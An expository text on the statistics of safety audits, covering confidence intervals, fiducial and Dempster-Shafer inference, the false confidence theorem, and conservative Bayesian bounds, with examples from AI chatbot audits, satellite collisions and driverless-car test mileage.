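An official with no prior knowledge has no better figure than 95% for a clean audit, and Fisher might have defended the 95% that way. The defense is weak, because lacking a better figure doesn't make this one right. The official knows that the success rate among clean audits of this system is either 100% or 0%. The 95% is an average over audits whose results differed from hers.

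### Two bubbles from a lost submarine

Sometimes the data do supply a better number, even without a prior. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) adapts an example that statisticians had discussed for decades. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the rescue hatch, which is exactly in the middle of the hull. Two bubbles rise independently from random points along the hull, and the rescuers use them to estimate the hatch's position, θ.

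One 50% confidence interval runs from the first bubble to the second. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so in half of all cases the hatch lies between them. This is the same as Student's interval for two measurements.

If the bubbles appear half a metre apart, the hatch must lie within 4.75 metres of their midpoint, because no bubble can be more than 5 metres from the hatch. In repeated trials with that spacing, the hatch falls equally often at every position in this 9.5-metre stretch. The interval covers half a metre of the stretch, so it contains the hatch in 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, of those trials. If the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the hatch must lie within half a metre of the midpoint, so the interval is certain to contain it.

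The overall figure of 50% is an average over different cases. The bubbles are at least 5 metres apart a quarter of the time, and the interval then always succeeds. In the other three-quarters of cases it succeeds a third of the time, which adds another 25 percentage points. A rescuer who sees bubbles half a metre apart and reports 50% confidence is quoting a correct long-run frequency, but the frequency for bubbles at that distance is also correct and about ten times lower.

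Other 50% procedures behave differently with the same bubbles:

| Procedure | Bubbles 0.5 m apart | Bubbles 9 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| From one bubble to the other | 5% | 100% |
| Midpoint plus or minus 1.46 m | 31% | 100% |
| Middle half of the possible positions | 50% | 50% |

The last procedure is Bayesian, with a prior that makes all positions equally likely, and Fisher's fiducial argument gives the same interval. Neyman preferred intervals that include false values as rarely as possible, and the best procedure by that standard is a variant of the first that drops any part of the interval where the hatch cannot be. Its success rate is still 5% for bubbles half a metre apart. With this procedure, bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres produce an interval from 1 to 1.5 that probably doesn't contain the hatch, while bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres produce the same interval and the hatch is certainly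 inside it.

The example counts strongly against anyone who applies the 50% to a computed interval without looking at the data, but less against Fisher, who would have insisted on taking the distance between the bubbles into account. In the submarine example, the success rate for a given distance is the same wherever the submarine lies, so the rescuers can replace the 50% with 5% and be sure that the new figure is better. The official with a clean audit knows that 95% may be the wrong figure for her, but the audit contains nothing like the distance between the bubbles that she could use to find a better one.

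The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich dismissed the submarine as an artificial case. In reply, Morey and colleagues used an ordinary sample of ten participants with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a 95% Student's interval from 0.1 to 0.4. If someone reliable then says that the true standard deviation is 0.15, the sample has overstated the spread by a factor of 1.4. Of all the Student's intervals from samples that overstate the spread by that much, 99.8% contain the true mean. The interval and the method's 95% success rate over all samples are unchanged, but nobody who knew the true standard deviation would use that rate to describe this interval.

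### How researchers read an interval

These arguments would matter less in practice if people who use confidence intervals already treated the percentage as a property of the method. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested this with 120 researchers and 34 master's students in psychology, and 442 first-year students who had not yet taken a course in statistical inference. Participants read about a fictional professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement didn't follow logically from the professor's result. The instructions said that all, several or none of the statements might be correct. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false.

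| Statement (shortened) | First-years who agreed | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The probability that the true mean is 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. There is a 95% probability that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
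| 5. We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| 6. In repeated experiments, the true mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

On average, the researchers agreed with 3.45 of the six statements and the first-years with 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers and 2% of the first-years rejected all six. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better. The correlation between self-rated experience and the number of statements accepted was 0.04.

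Statements 4 and 5 matter most for an audit. Statement 4 is the official's reading of her report, and 59% of the researchers accepted it. Statement 5 is the usual wording of audit reports and medical papers. Hoekstra and colleagues count it as false because it applies the 95% to two particular numbers, but a respondent may have agreed with it as the conventional way to report an interval, without misunderstanding the interval.

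Miller and Ulrich made a broader objection of this kind. They argued that respondents might have meant "probability" in another ordinary sense, under which the first five statements are acceptable. Morey and colleagues checked this against the data. Anyone using that sense should accept the first five statements and reject the sixth, in which the true mean varies from one experiment to the next. Only seven of the 151 respondents above first-year level did so, while 11% accepted all six. Many respondents were also inconsistent, whatever they meant by probability. A 95% probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 implies at least a 95% probability that it is above zero, but only 51% of those who accepted statement 4 accepted statement 1.

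García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, object to the survey's design instead. With six false statements and no "don't know" option, every guess of "true" counts as a misunderstanding. They also point out that "likely" in statement 3 is vague, and that statement 6 tests whether people know that a population mean is fixed, which isn't specific to confidence intervals. They repeated the survey with first-year and master's students and added two statements they considered correct. First-years accepted the correct and incorrect statements equally often, as one would expect from guessing. Master's students were more likely to accept the correct ones, and the difference grew when the analysis excluded answers the students would have preferred not to give.

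These objections seem right about the questionnaire, and the first-years' results probably show little except guesswork. But one of the two added statements gives a probability of 0.95 to the claim that the mean is in the professor's interval. This is almost the same as statement 4. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) note that other writers have disputed it, and they reject it themselves. A student who agreed with it may have understood intervals well or may have made the mistake the survey was meant to detect.

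The review covers about 12 studies of confidence intervals with more than 5,700 participants. In several of them, medical residents and nursing teachers answered 12% to 46% of the interval questions correctly. Lytsy and colleagues also criticize some of the surveys for marking wrong answers as right, including one that treated "there is a 95% likelihood that the true value lies inside the interval" as the best answer.

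None of this directly shows how safety auditors or officials would read a one-sided bound on a failure rate. But if more than half of a group of working researchers accept statement 4, a company that prints "95% confidence" in an audit summary should expect many readers to read it as a probability about the system.

### When is 95% a reasonable default?

The best reply to all these criticisms is more modest than Fisher's. Miller and Ulrich suggest that "95% confident" is shorthand for saying that the statement is a random choice from a collection of statements that are 95% accurate, and that "we have no other basis on which to judge the accuracy of the statement". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana compare a computed interval to a scratch card that nobody can scratch. The card is already a winner or a loser, but people who know what share of the printed cards are winners can sensibly use that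 share as their degree of belief. On this view, the 95% is a default to use until there is a better basis for judging the interval.

Attaching the 95% to one audited system is hard to fault as a default when the person doing so hasn't seen the bound. Suppose an auditor tests a system, calculates the 95% bound and seals it in an envelope. An official knows only that the auditor used a rule with at least 95% coverage. If asked how likely the number inside is to be at or above the system's failure rate, she should say at least 95%, whatever mix of systems the auditor works with.

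When she opens the envelope and reads 0.0998%, she learns that the audit was clean. Whether she can keep the 95% depends on whether that result is evidence about the rule's success. If a weighing scale has the same spread of errors for every object, someone who has no idea what is on it can't learn from a reading of 7 kilograms whether the error was large or small. In that case she can keep her default after seeing the reading, and it matches the answer from a uniform prior. Perezgonzalez (2017), commenting on Morey and colleagues, notes that under uninformative priors, confidence and credible intervals may not differ in practical use.

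In the audit example with two kinds of system, by contrast, every bound that was too low came from a clean audit, so a clean result is evidence about whether the rule has succeeded. An official who has seen that result can still attach 95% to the bound only if she has reason to think that at least 95% of clean audits like this one come from systems whose failure rates are below it. In the example, she would need to know that no more than about 59% of the systems were of the worse kind. That information has to come from outside the audit, as a prior does.

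Morey and colleagues reply to Miller and Ulrich that there is nearly always some other basis for judging a statement, because the same interval belongs to many groups with different success rates. This goes slightly too far, since a user may know that such groups exist without knowing the success rate in any of them, as the official does after a clean audit. But the point holds for most audits of deployed AI systems, because the people who commission them usually have other information. They may have incident reports from an earlier version or results from a similar product, or know that the company audited ten versions and sent in one.

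An audit fully meets the condition before anyone has seen the result. Afterwards, the condition holds only for someone who sees no connection between the result and whether the rule succeeded. The official with a clean report can see a connection, so the condition does not hold for the official.

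## Have later versions of fiducial inference restored the probability reading?

Fisher's argument works only if a hidden random quantity keeps the same distribution after the data are observed, and he never found a general reason why it should. Since the 1960s, other statisticians have rebuilt the argument in several ways, but their versions either don't give θ a single probability or give one without a guaranteed success rate.

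### Dempster's lower and upper probabilities

Between 1966 and 1968, Arthur Dempster extended the argument to counts by accepting that the data can only narrow the unknown value to a range. *Dempster–Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* (2010) describes his model, which applies directly to an audit. As in the derivation of the Clopper–Pearson bound, each test case has a random number between 0 and 1, and the system fails the case if the number is below θ. If all 3,000 cases pass, no number is below θ, so θ lies between zero and the smallest number, M.

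M is unobserved, but before the test it has a 95.03% probability (1 − 0.999^3000) of being at most 0.1%. Like Fisher, Dempster still uses this distribution after the test. The lower probability of a claim is the chance that every value from zero to M satisfies it, so that the claim must be true. The upper probability is the chance that at least one of those values does, so that the claim may be true.

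| Claim after 3,000 clean cases | Fiducial distribution from the upper limits | Dempster's lower probability | Dempster's upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is at most 0.05% | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| θ is at most 0.1% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| θ is above 0.1% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| θ is between 0.05% and 0.1% | 17% | 0% | 22% |

If "θ is at most 0.1%" had a single probability of 95%, the other 5% would go to higher rates. Dempster leaves that 5% uncommitted, which seems right because a clean audit contains no evidence that the system ever fails. After one failure, θ lies between the smallest and second-smallest numbers, and the same claim has a lower probability of 80% and an upper probability of 95%. The Beta distributions gave the same two figures earlier. *Inferential Models* (2026) notes that the construction reproduces the exact binomial tail probabilities in this way.

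Dempster's pair of numbers reflects ignorance better than a single number would, but the 95% still depends on the disputed step. In the earlier example where nine systems in ten had a θ of 0.12%, only 75% of clean audits came from systems that met the limit, which is outside his range of 95% to 100%. He could reply that his method is for people who don't know the mix of systems. But then the range can't be relied on to contain the share an official would find if she could count.

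Dawid doubts that the step is legitimate for counts. From an audit with failures, we learn that the failed cases had the smallest hidden numbers. How we should adjust for this depends on what else we might have learned, as Dawid shows with a father of two who says "One of them is a boy". The chance of two boys is 1 in 3 if the father was answering "Do you have a boy?", but zero if he was answering "How many boys do you have?" In Dempster's model, no single question fits all the possible audit results, so Dawid thinks it debatable whether the hidden numbers can keep their distribution.

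People have still used the theory. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a paper from 2000 that applies it to sampling in financial audits.

### Picking one value from the range

Jan Hannig's generalised fiducial inference (2009) turns the range back into a single distribution. After drawing a value of M, the statistician also draws one value of θ between zero and M, by a rule chosen in advance. Repeating this many times gives an ordinary probability distribution for θ.

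The rule matters a great deal when an audit is clean. Always taking the top of the range gives a 95% probability that θ is at most 0.1%. Drawing evenly from the range raises that probability to 98.9%, and always taking the bottom gives a 100% probability that the system never fails. Dawid sees no principled way to choose among such rules, though a statistician can look for one whose limits have good coverage. The even draw has poor coverage. Its 95% bound after a clean audit is 0.059%, and when θ is just above that value, 17% of audits are clean and give too low a bound, so coverage is about 83%.

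Hannig's method produces a probability distribution for θ in the mathematical sense, and with plenty of data its limits usually have close to their stated coverage. An auditor looking for rare failures sees few or none, so this large-sample argument is of little help.

### Distributions made of bounds

Min-ge Xie and Kesar Singh, and separately Tore Schweder and Nils Hjort, kept Fisher's distribution but dropped his interpretation of it. A confidence distribution is a function H of the data and the parameter that meets two conditions. For any given data, H rises from 0 to 1 as the parameter increases, like a cumulative distribution function. At the true value of the parameter, H is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 over repeated samples.

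For the traveller who landed T kilometres from the centre of a city, H is 1 − T²/R² for any radius R above T. This is Fisher's fiducial distribution, but it is now used as a list of upper bounds on the radius, one for each confidence level. Each bound's coverage equals its confidence level, so the 95% bound has 95% coverage, and this doesn't require the radius to be random. For counts, the second condition can hold only approximately, because no fixed rule has exact coverage.

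This is a sound way to publish many bounds at once, but like Neyman's intervals, it doesn't give the official a probability that the failure rate is below a given bound. Because the function looks like a probability distribution, people may calculate with it as if it were one. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, quotes a warning from Schweder and Hjort that confidence distributions for several parameters together "might easily lead the statistician astray".

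### What happens to μ²

The trouble can start with a single parameter. In the earlier example, where one measurement x estimates a mean μ with a standard deviation of 1, the fiducial distribution for μ² has an average of x² + 1. But measurement error already makes x² larger than μ² by 1 on average, so a sensible correction would subtract 1 instead of adding it.

With one measurement the distortion is small unless μ is close to zero, but it adds up over many measurements. Dawid considers estimating the sum of the squared means from 50 such measurements, each with its own mean. When the squared measurements add up to about 100, the measurement errors account for about 50 of that, so the true sum is probably near 50. The joint fiducial distribution gives a 95% interval from 109 to 196, while an interval based on how the sum of squares varies from sample to sample runs from 21 to 89.

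This happens because coverage applies only to particular claims, such as "μ is below this limit". The rules of probability then assign a number to every other claim about μ, such as "μ² is above 0.5", but the derivation doesn't ensure that this number matches how often such claims are true. Conditioning can also go wrong. Dempster showed in 1963 that two equally natural ways of conditioning the fiducial distribution on the ratio of a normal mean to its standard deviation give different answers.

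### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017; journal version 2019) proved in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that every method of this type has the same weakness. Whatever the parameter's true value, there is a false claim about it to which the method gives at least 99% probability in at least 99.9% of repeated samples. The same is true for any other choice of probability and frequency below 100%, though the false claim may differ.

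The theorem assumes that the parameter varies continuously and that for each data set the method gives a probability distribution whose density has a finite peak. It covers most Bayesian posteriors as well as fiducial and confidence distributions. The proof uses an interval around the true value that is small enough to get hardly any probability, however good the data are. The false claim that the parameter lies outside the interval therefore gets nearly all the probability.

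Their main example is the risk that two satellites collide. Trackers estimate how far apart the satellites will pass, with an error that often runs to hundreds of metres, while the satellites measure only a few metres. Analysts put a bell-shaped distribution around the estimate and calculate the probability that the true distance is less than the satellites' combined radius. If the tracking error is ten times that radius, the calculated probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit, and worse tracking lowers that limit further. The analyst will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whether or not they are.

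A lower alarm threshold doesn't solve this. A NASA team treated any encounter with a calculated probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that, when two satellites are heading straight for each other, this threshold would catch 91.2% of cases if the error is ten times the combined radius and 64.8% if it is 20 times. Above about 34 times, it would catch none. For a combined radius of 5 metres, the alarm can't go off until the error falls below 170 metres.

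One objection is that the theorem concerns claims nobody would make, such as "θ is not extremely close to 0.0537%". *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) concedes that the result is in a sense trivial for such claims but argues that the problem goes further. In Martin's example, a straight line is fitted to 25 points. The true line crosses zero at −3, and the false claim is that it crosses above −1. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian analysis often gave this ordinary-looking claim a high probability. Martin reports a conjecture that the problem arises mainly for non-linear functions of the parameters, such as the ratio that determines where a line crosses zero.

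A Bayesian has a better reply, which is that posterior probabilities are meant to be right on average over the prior, not for each fixed value of the parameter. If the distances at which satellites pass each other are distributed as the prior assumes, then one in 200 encounters with a calculated probability of 0.5% ends in a collision, so 0.5% is the correct figure. Collision courses usually get low probabilities because they are rare among encounters with similar tracking data. An operator who finds one chance in 200 too high should set a lower threshold or pay for better tracking.

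This reply works for someone who believes the prior, and Balch and colleagues accept that their criticism may not apply to a posterior whose prior describes real frequencies. Someone using a fiducial distribution cannot give this reply, because they have no prior to average over, and it is weak for someone who chose a default prior for convenience. The theorem is therefore most damaging to attempts to get a probability from the data alone.

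The theorem does not affect every claim. For "θ is at most 0.1%", the figure from the upper limits has the same protection as the confidence bound because both come from the same calculation.

### Ten failure types and one total

The protection disappears when an audit combines several rates. Suppose auditors check the same 3,000 cases for ten types of failure, such as leaked personal data or dangerous medical advice, and each failed case has only one type of failure. They find no failures and want to know the total failure rate.

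If they take the fiducial distribution for each type from its upper limits and add the ten as independent quantities, the total has a 95% probability of being below 0.52% and a 95% probability of being above 0.18%. If they ignore the types and count failed cases, the total has a 95% fiducial probability of being below 0.0998%, so two contradictory claims each have a 95% probability based on the same clean audit.

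The high probability that the total is above 0.18% comes from adding the ten distributions. Each has an average of about 0.033%, or one failure in 3,000, even though the auditors saw no failures, so the average of the total is about 0.33%. Any observed failures would push the total higher, so every possible audit gives a probability of at least 95% that the total is above 0.18%, even if the system never fails. This is false confidence about a claim that people might well make, for example when they compare this system with another that auditors checked for only one type of failure.

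A Bayesian would blame the prior. Ten uniform priors, one for each type, imply an expected total of 500% before testing, which is absurd, and an assessor who had thought about the total would have chosen different priors. Someone who adds fiducial distributions has no prior to inspect. Here the error at least makes an approval decision more cautious, whereas with the satellites it made a dangerous situation look safe. Coverage of the single rates doesn't show which direction the error will take.

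Confidence bounds are easier to combine. If each of ten bounds has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. When none is too low, their sum is at least the total of the true failure rates, so adding ten 99.5% bounds gives a 95% bound on that total. If each test has 3,000 cases and no failures, each bound is 0.176% and the sum is 1.76%. Adding ten ordinary 95% bounds gives 1.0%, but this argument guarantees only 50% confidence in that sum.

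Balch and colleagues recommend the same approach for satellites. The operator draws a region around each satellite's estimated position with about 99.9% confidence and moves a satellite whenever the two regions overlap. If the two satellites are on a collision course, the chance that the regions fail to overlap is at most 0.227%, however poor the tracking is. Poor tracking makes the regions larger and leads to more unnecessary manoeuvres, which the operator can see.

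The summed bound of 1.76% is far higher than the 0.0998% from counting failed cases. Auditors who care about the total should check every case for all failure types and count the cases with any failure. They should add bounds only when they can't do this, for example because each type needs its own test set.

### Inferential models

Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu wanted to keep Dempster's pairs of probabilities and add a guarantee that holds for every claim. In the version Martin now recommends, the auditor calculates, for each possible failure rate, how often a system with that rate would give a result that fits the rate no better than the observed result does. A result's fit to a rate is its probability at that rate divided by its highest probability at any rate.

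If θ is 0.1%, a clean audit has a probability of 4.97%. Nine or more failures would fit that rate even worse and have a probability of 0.38%. The plausibility of 0.1% is the sum of these two probabilities, about 5.3%. The upper probability of a claim is the highest plausibility among the rates that satisfy it, and the lower probability is 100% minus the upper probability of the opposite claim. "θ is at most 0.1%" therefore has a lower probability of 94.7% and an upper probability of 100%.

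The 94.7% is slightly below Dempster's 95.03% because this measure of fit also counts against results with too many failures. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) covers the mirror image of a clean audit, in which every trial is a success. For ten trials, its 95% set of success rates starts at 73.3%, while the one-sided bound is 74.1%. An auditor who measures fit by the failure count alone gets the one-sided bound, and in a clean audit her lower and upper probabilities match Dempster's.

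Martin and Liu add a guarantee, which they call validity. Whatever the true θ, at most 5% of repeated audits give a lower probability of 95% or more to any false claim, even if someone chooses the claim after seeing the results. This is possible because the method takes the highest plausibility among the possibilities instead of summing over them, as probability theory does, so many weakly supported possibilities can't add up to strong support for a false claim. In the example with ten failure types, a total of zero remains fully plausible after a clean audit, so the claim that the total is above 0.18% gets a lower probability of zero.

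This is the most successful repair so far, but its guarantee is still about repeated audits. As with the confidence bound, every clean audit of a system whose θ is 0.12% gives strong support to the false claim that θ is at most 0.1%. An official with a clean audit can say that the data support the claim to degree 95% on a scale with known error rates, but she can't say what share of clean audits like hers come from systems that meet the limit.

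The method can also produce a single estimate of the chance that the system fails on its next use. After ten successes in ten trials, a uniform prior gives an 8.3% chance that the next trial fails, and the Jeffreys prior gives 4.5%. Martin and colleagues choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected squared error and get a value between the two. They need no prior for this, but they must choose how to penalize errors.

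They also assume that the user knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand, which they call "quite unrealistic". People who commission an audit usually know something about the system, and Martin is working on versions that accept partial prior knowledge.

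## What must an auditor assume to state a probability that the system is safe enough?

Bayesian inference lets an auditor combine the test result with what she knew about the system beforehand. The 3,000 clean cases determine how strongly the evidence favours one failure rate over another. For example, a clean result is about 15 times as likely if the failure rate θ is 0.01% as if it is 0.1%. To calculate the probability that the system meets a limit of 0.1%, she also needs a prior, which must be based on evidence from outside the test.

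### Where a prior could come from

The best source for a prior would be a record of comparable systems. Even Fisher accepted a prior when the unknown came from a population with a known mix of values. Suppose a company has monitored its last 20 chatbots in use, and 12 failed on at most 0.01% of uses. If nothing sets the new chatbot apart from those 20, then 60% is a reasonable starting probability that its failure rate is also at most 0.01%. But few companies have such records, and someone still has to judge whether a chatbot built on a new model is comparable to the old ones.

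Assessors could also count how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong. Strigini (2023) proposes studying this history for each kind of system and claim, and asks whether mature fields such as aviation and nuclear power could supply it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of thorough pre-operation assessments that went badly wrong. If one in ten such claims has failed for similar systems, an assessor would need a special reason to start with more than 90% confidence in a new claim.

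The company has often run an earlier version of the same system for months, but an auditor who uses that record as evidence must assume that the update did not make failures much more frequent. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, examine claims of this type, such as "proven in use", which apply evidence from one setting to another. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models of improvement to 51 months of Waymo road tests, during which human drivers had to take over from the software 528 times. After they corrected the models for past errors, most of them roughly agreed, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But they warn against using such forecasts to approve a safety-critical system. The latest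 update could have made failures far more frequent, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

Design evidence can be stronger if a simple component guards a complicated one. Zhao and colleagues describe a driverless car with a backup system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. The backup doesn't need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Similarly, a chatbot might have a filter that blocks every reply containing a card number. Evidence about the filter supports a prior on how often the chatbot leaks card numbers, but not on how often it gives bad medical advice.

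*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) adds the quality of the development process and the expertise of the team. For machine-learning components, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) also mentions "shadow mode", in which a component runs alongside the real system and engineers record its outputs but don't use them to control anything.

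Converting all this into probabilities still takes expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that experts find it hard to describe their full uncertainty about a failure rate, and that even one or two points of the distribution are hard to obtain from them. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 80% confident that θ is below 0.1%", but not the full distribution. If the assessor fills in the rest with a convenient formula, she adds assumptions that nobody believes, and after a clean audit those assumptions can determine the answer, as the gap between the uniform and Jeffreys priors showed.

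### Using only the beliefs one can defend

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, rather than a full prior distribution. She then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors gives.

Bishop and colleagues, who started this line of work, were motivated partly by the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed its protection software to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident the software met the limit of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as the true rate.

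This reasoning is unsafe without testing. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that θ is at most 0.001% and says nothing more. The remaining 1% could be the probability that the system fails every time, so the chance of a failure on the next use could be as high as 1.001%. In that case, even a claim of 0.1% would be too low by a factor of ten. Clean tests quickly remove this danger, because a system that fails every time can't pass any. After 3,000 clean cases, the highest chance of failure consistent with the expert's statement is about 0.0011%.

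An upper bound works similarly. Before the test, the assessor holds probability π that the failure rate θ is at most ε, which is below the limit b that she wants to establish. After n tests without a failure, she weights each possible rate by its prior probability multiplied by (1 − θ)^n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests at that rate. Her posterior confidence that θ is at most b is the share of the total weight on rates up to b.

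To find the lowest possible confidence, she arranges the prior as unfavourably as her statement allows. The probability π must lie between 0 and ε, and it earns the least credit if all of it sits at ε, where a clean test is least likely. The remaining 1 − π would count in the system's favour anywhere up to b, so she moves it above b. There it does the most damage just above b, since higher rates would make a clean test less likely. This gives

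confidence that θ ≤ b is at least π(1 − ε)^n / [π(1 − ε)^n + (1 − π)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general theorem that allows for failures, and it reduces to this formula when there are none.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that the system meets the limit are at least π/(1 − π) multiplied by (1 − ε)^n/(1 − b)^n. For 3,000 clean cases, an ε of 0.01% and a limit of 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.741/0.0497, or 14.9. The results depend heavily on π:

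| Prior confidence that θ is at most 0.01% | Lowest confidence that θ is at most 0.1% after 3,000 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |

The ordinary confidence bound needs 2,995 clean cases whatever anyone believed beforehand.

The uniform prior starts with only a 0.1% probability that the system meets the limit, yet it leads to 95%, compared with 62% for the conservative prior. Its result is higher because it spreads the rest of its weight over failure rates so high that a short run of clean cases rules most of them out. The conservative prior puts that weight just above 0.1%, where a system would still pass all 3,000 cases one time in 20.

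An assessor can support higher confidence if she can justify a second prior belief. Suppose she starts with 10% confidence that θ is at most 0.01%. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief that θ is at most 0.1% is 62%. If she can also justify 70% prior confidence that θ is at most 0.05%, that minimum rises to 93%.

No number of test cases without a failure gives the auditor any guaranteed confidence in a bound below 0.01% unless she can defend a belief about lower failure rates. Her stated belief is consistent with a failure rate θ of exactly 0.01%, so her guaranteed confidence in any smaller bound stays at zero.

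### Why the worst case changes

Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism depends on the claim. The worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, even with the same beliefs and test results.

Suppose the assessor with π = 50% asks how likely it is that the next 3,000 uses will also be free of failures. The lowest answer consistent with her belief is 61%, which comes from a prior that puts the other 50% at a θ of 0.039%. The worst prior for the 0.1% bound would give 70%. A rate of 0.1% lowers the answer less because the clean test has already made that rate improbable, whereas a system with a θ of 0.039% often passes the test and then fails later. An assessor therefore can't use the same cautious prior for every question.

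Allowing for dependence between tests can also change how failure-free runs affect an assessor's confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the assessor has weak prior evidence, enough failure-free runs eventually reduce her confidence in the worst case.

A single failure also changes the worst case, which now puts all of π at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because a system with so low a rate would be very unlikely to fail in the test. With π = 90%, one failure in 3,000 cases lowers her guaranteed confidence that θ is at most 0.1% from 99.3% to 64% if she rules out rates below 0.001%, and to 15% if she rules out only rates below 0.0001%. Few assessors could justify choosing one of these limits over the other, so the method is much easier to use when there are no failures.

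### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

The best-known estimate of the test mileage driverless cars need comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. As Zhao and colleagues report it, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The 275 million figure comes from the rule of three, with miles in place of test cases, since 3 divided by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

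Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars 100 times as safe as human drivers, and asked how many fatality-free miles it would need for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the company is 90% confident beforehand that it has met its target, it needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If it is 50% confident, it needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

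In this example, 69 million miles is enough because the company starts out with strong confidence in its cars. If it is 90% sure of being 100 times as safe as human drivers, it is already at least 90% sure of being as safe as them, so the driving only has to raise its confidence from 90% to 95%. Being 100 times as safe means about one fatality in 9 billion miles, and the company needs evidence for that before it has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations and a verified backup system as grounds for the 90%, but in their example the figure is an assumption. They say that the problem of supporting prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is still unsolved.

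After a fatality, prior confidence no longer reduces the number of miles needed. By their formula, the company with 90% prior confidence would need about 1.56 billion miles in total to make the same claim, compared with 435 million for the ordinary confidence bound. This assumes that the fatality rate can't be lower than one in 10^15 miles, a limit they justify by noting that tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

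In another comparison, they assume 43 fatalities and a target 20% below the human rate. The classical method needs about 5 billion miles, and theirs needs 79 billion. They defend the larger number as in the interest of public safety, because it avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in a complete prior. But much of the 79 billion comes from the floor. A floor of one fatality in 10^12 miles would lower the requirement to about 45 billion, and there is little evidence for choosing between the two floors.

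### Rates too low to test

A large fleet could conceivably drive RAND's mileage, but some industries require failure rates that no test could confirm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems, and one per trillion hours for a processor in urban trains. They don't consider the aircraft figure excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

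To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 342 years for 1,000 computers in parallel. Even if they start with 90% confidence that the system is 100 times better than required, the conservative formula still gives about 86,000 years for one computer.

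Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test records from a command and control system in which engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, but the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the system less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and running the system for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

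Ricky Butler and George Finelli published a similar conclusion the same year, in a paper whose title refers to the "infeasibility" of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software. Bishop and colleagues cite both papers for the view that some industries require levels of reliability that nobody could ever convincingly claim high confidence in.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining tests with design analysis and good engineering practice raises the level of safety that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough to close the gap. Some of these systems may well meet their targets even though no one can show it.

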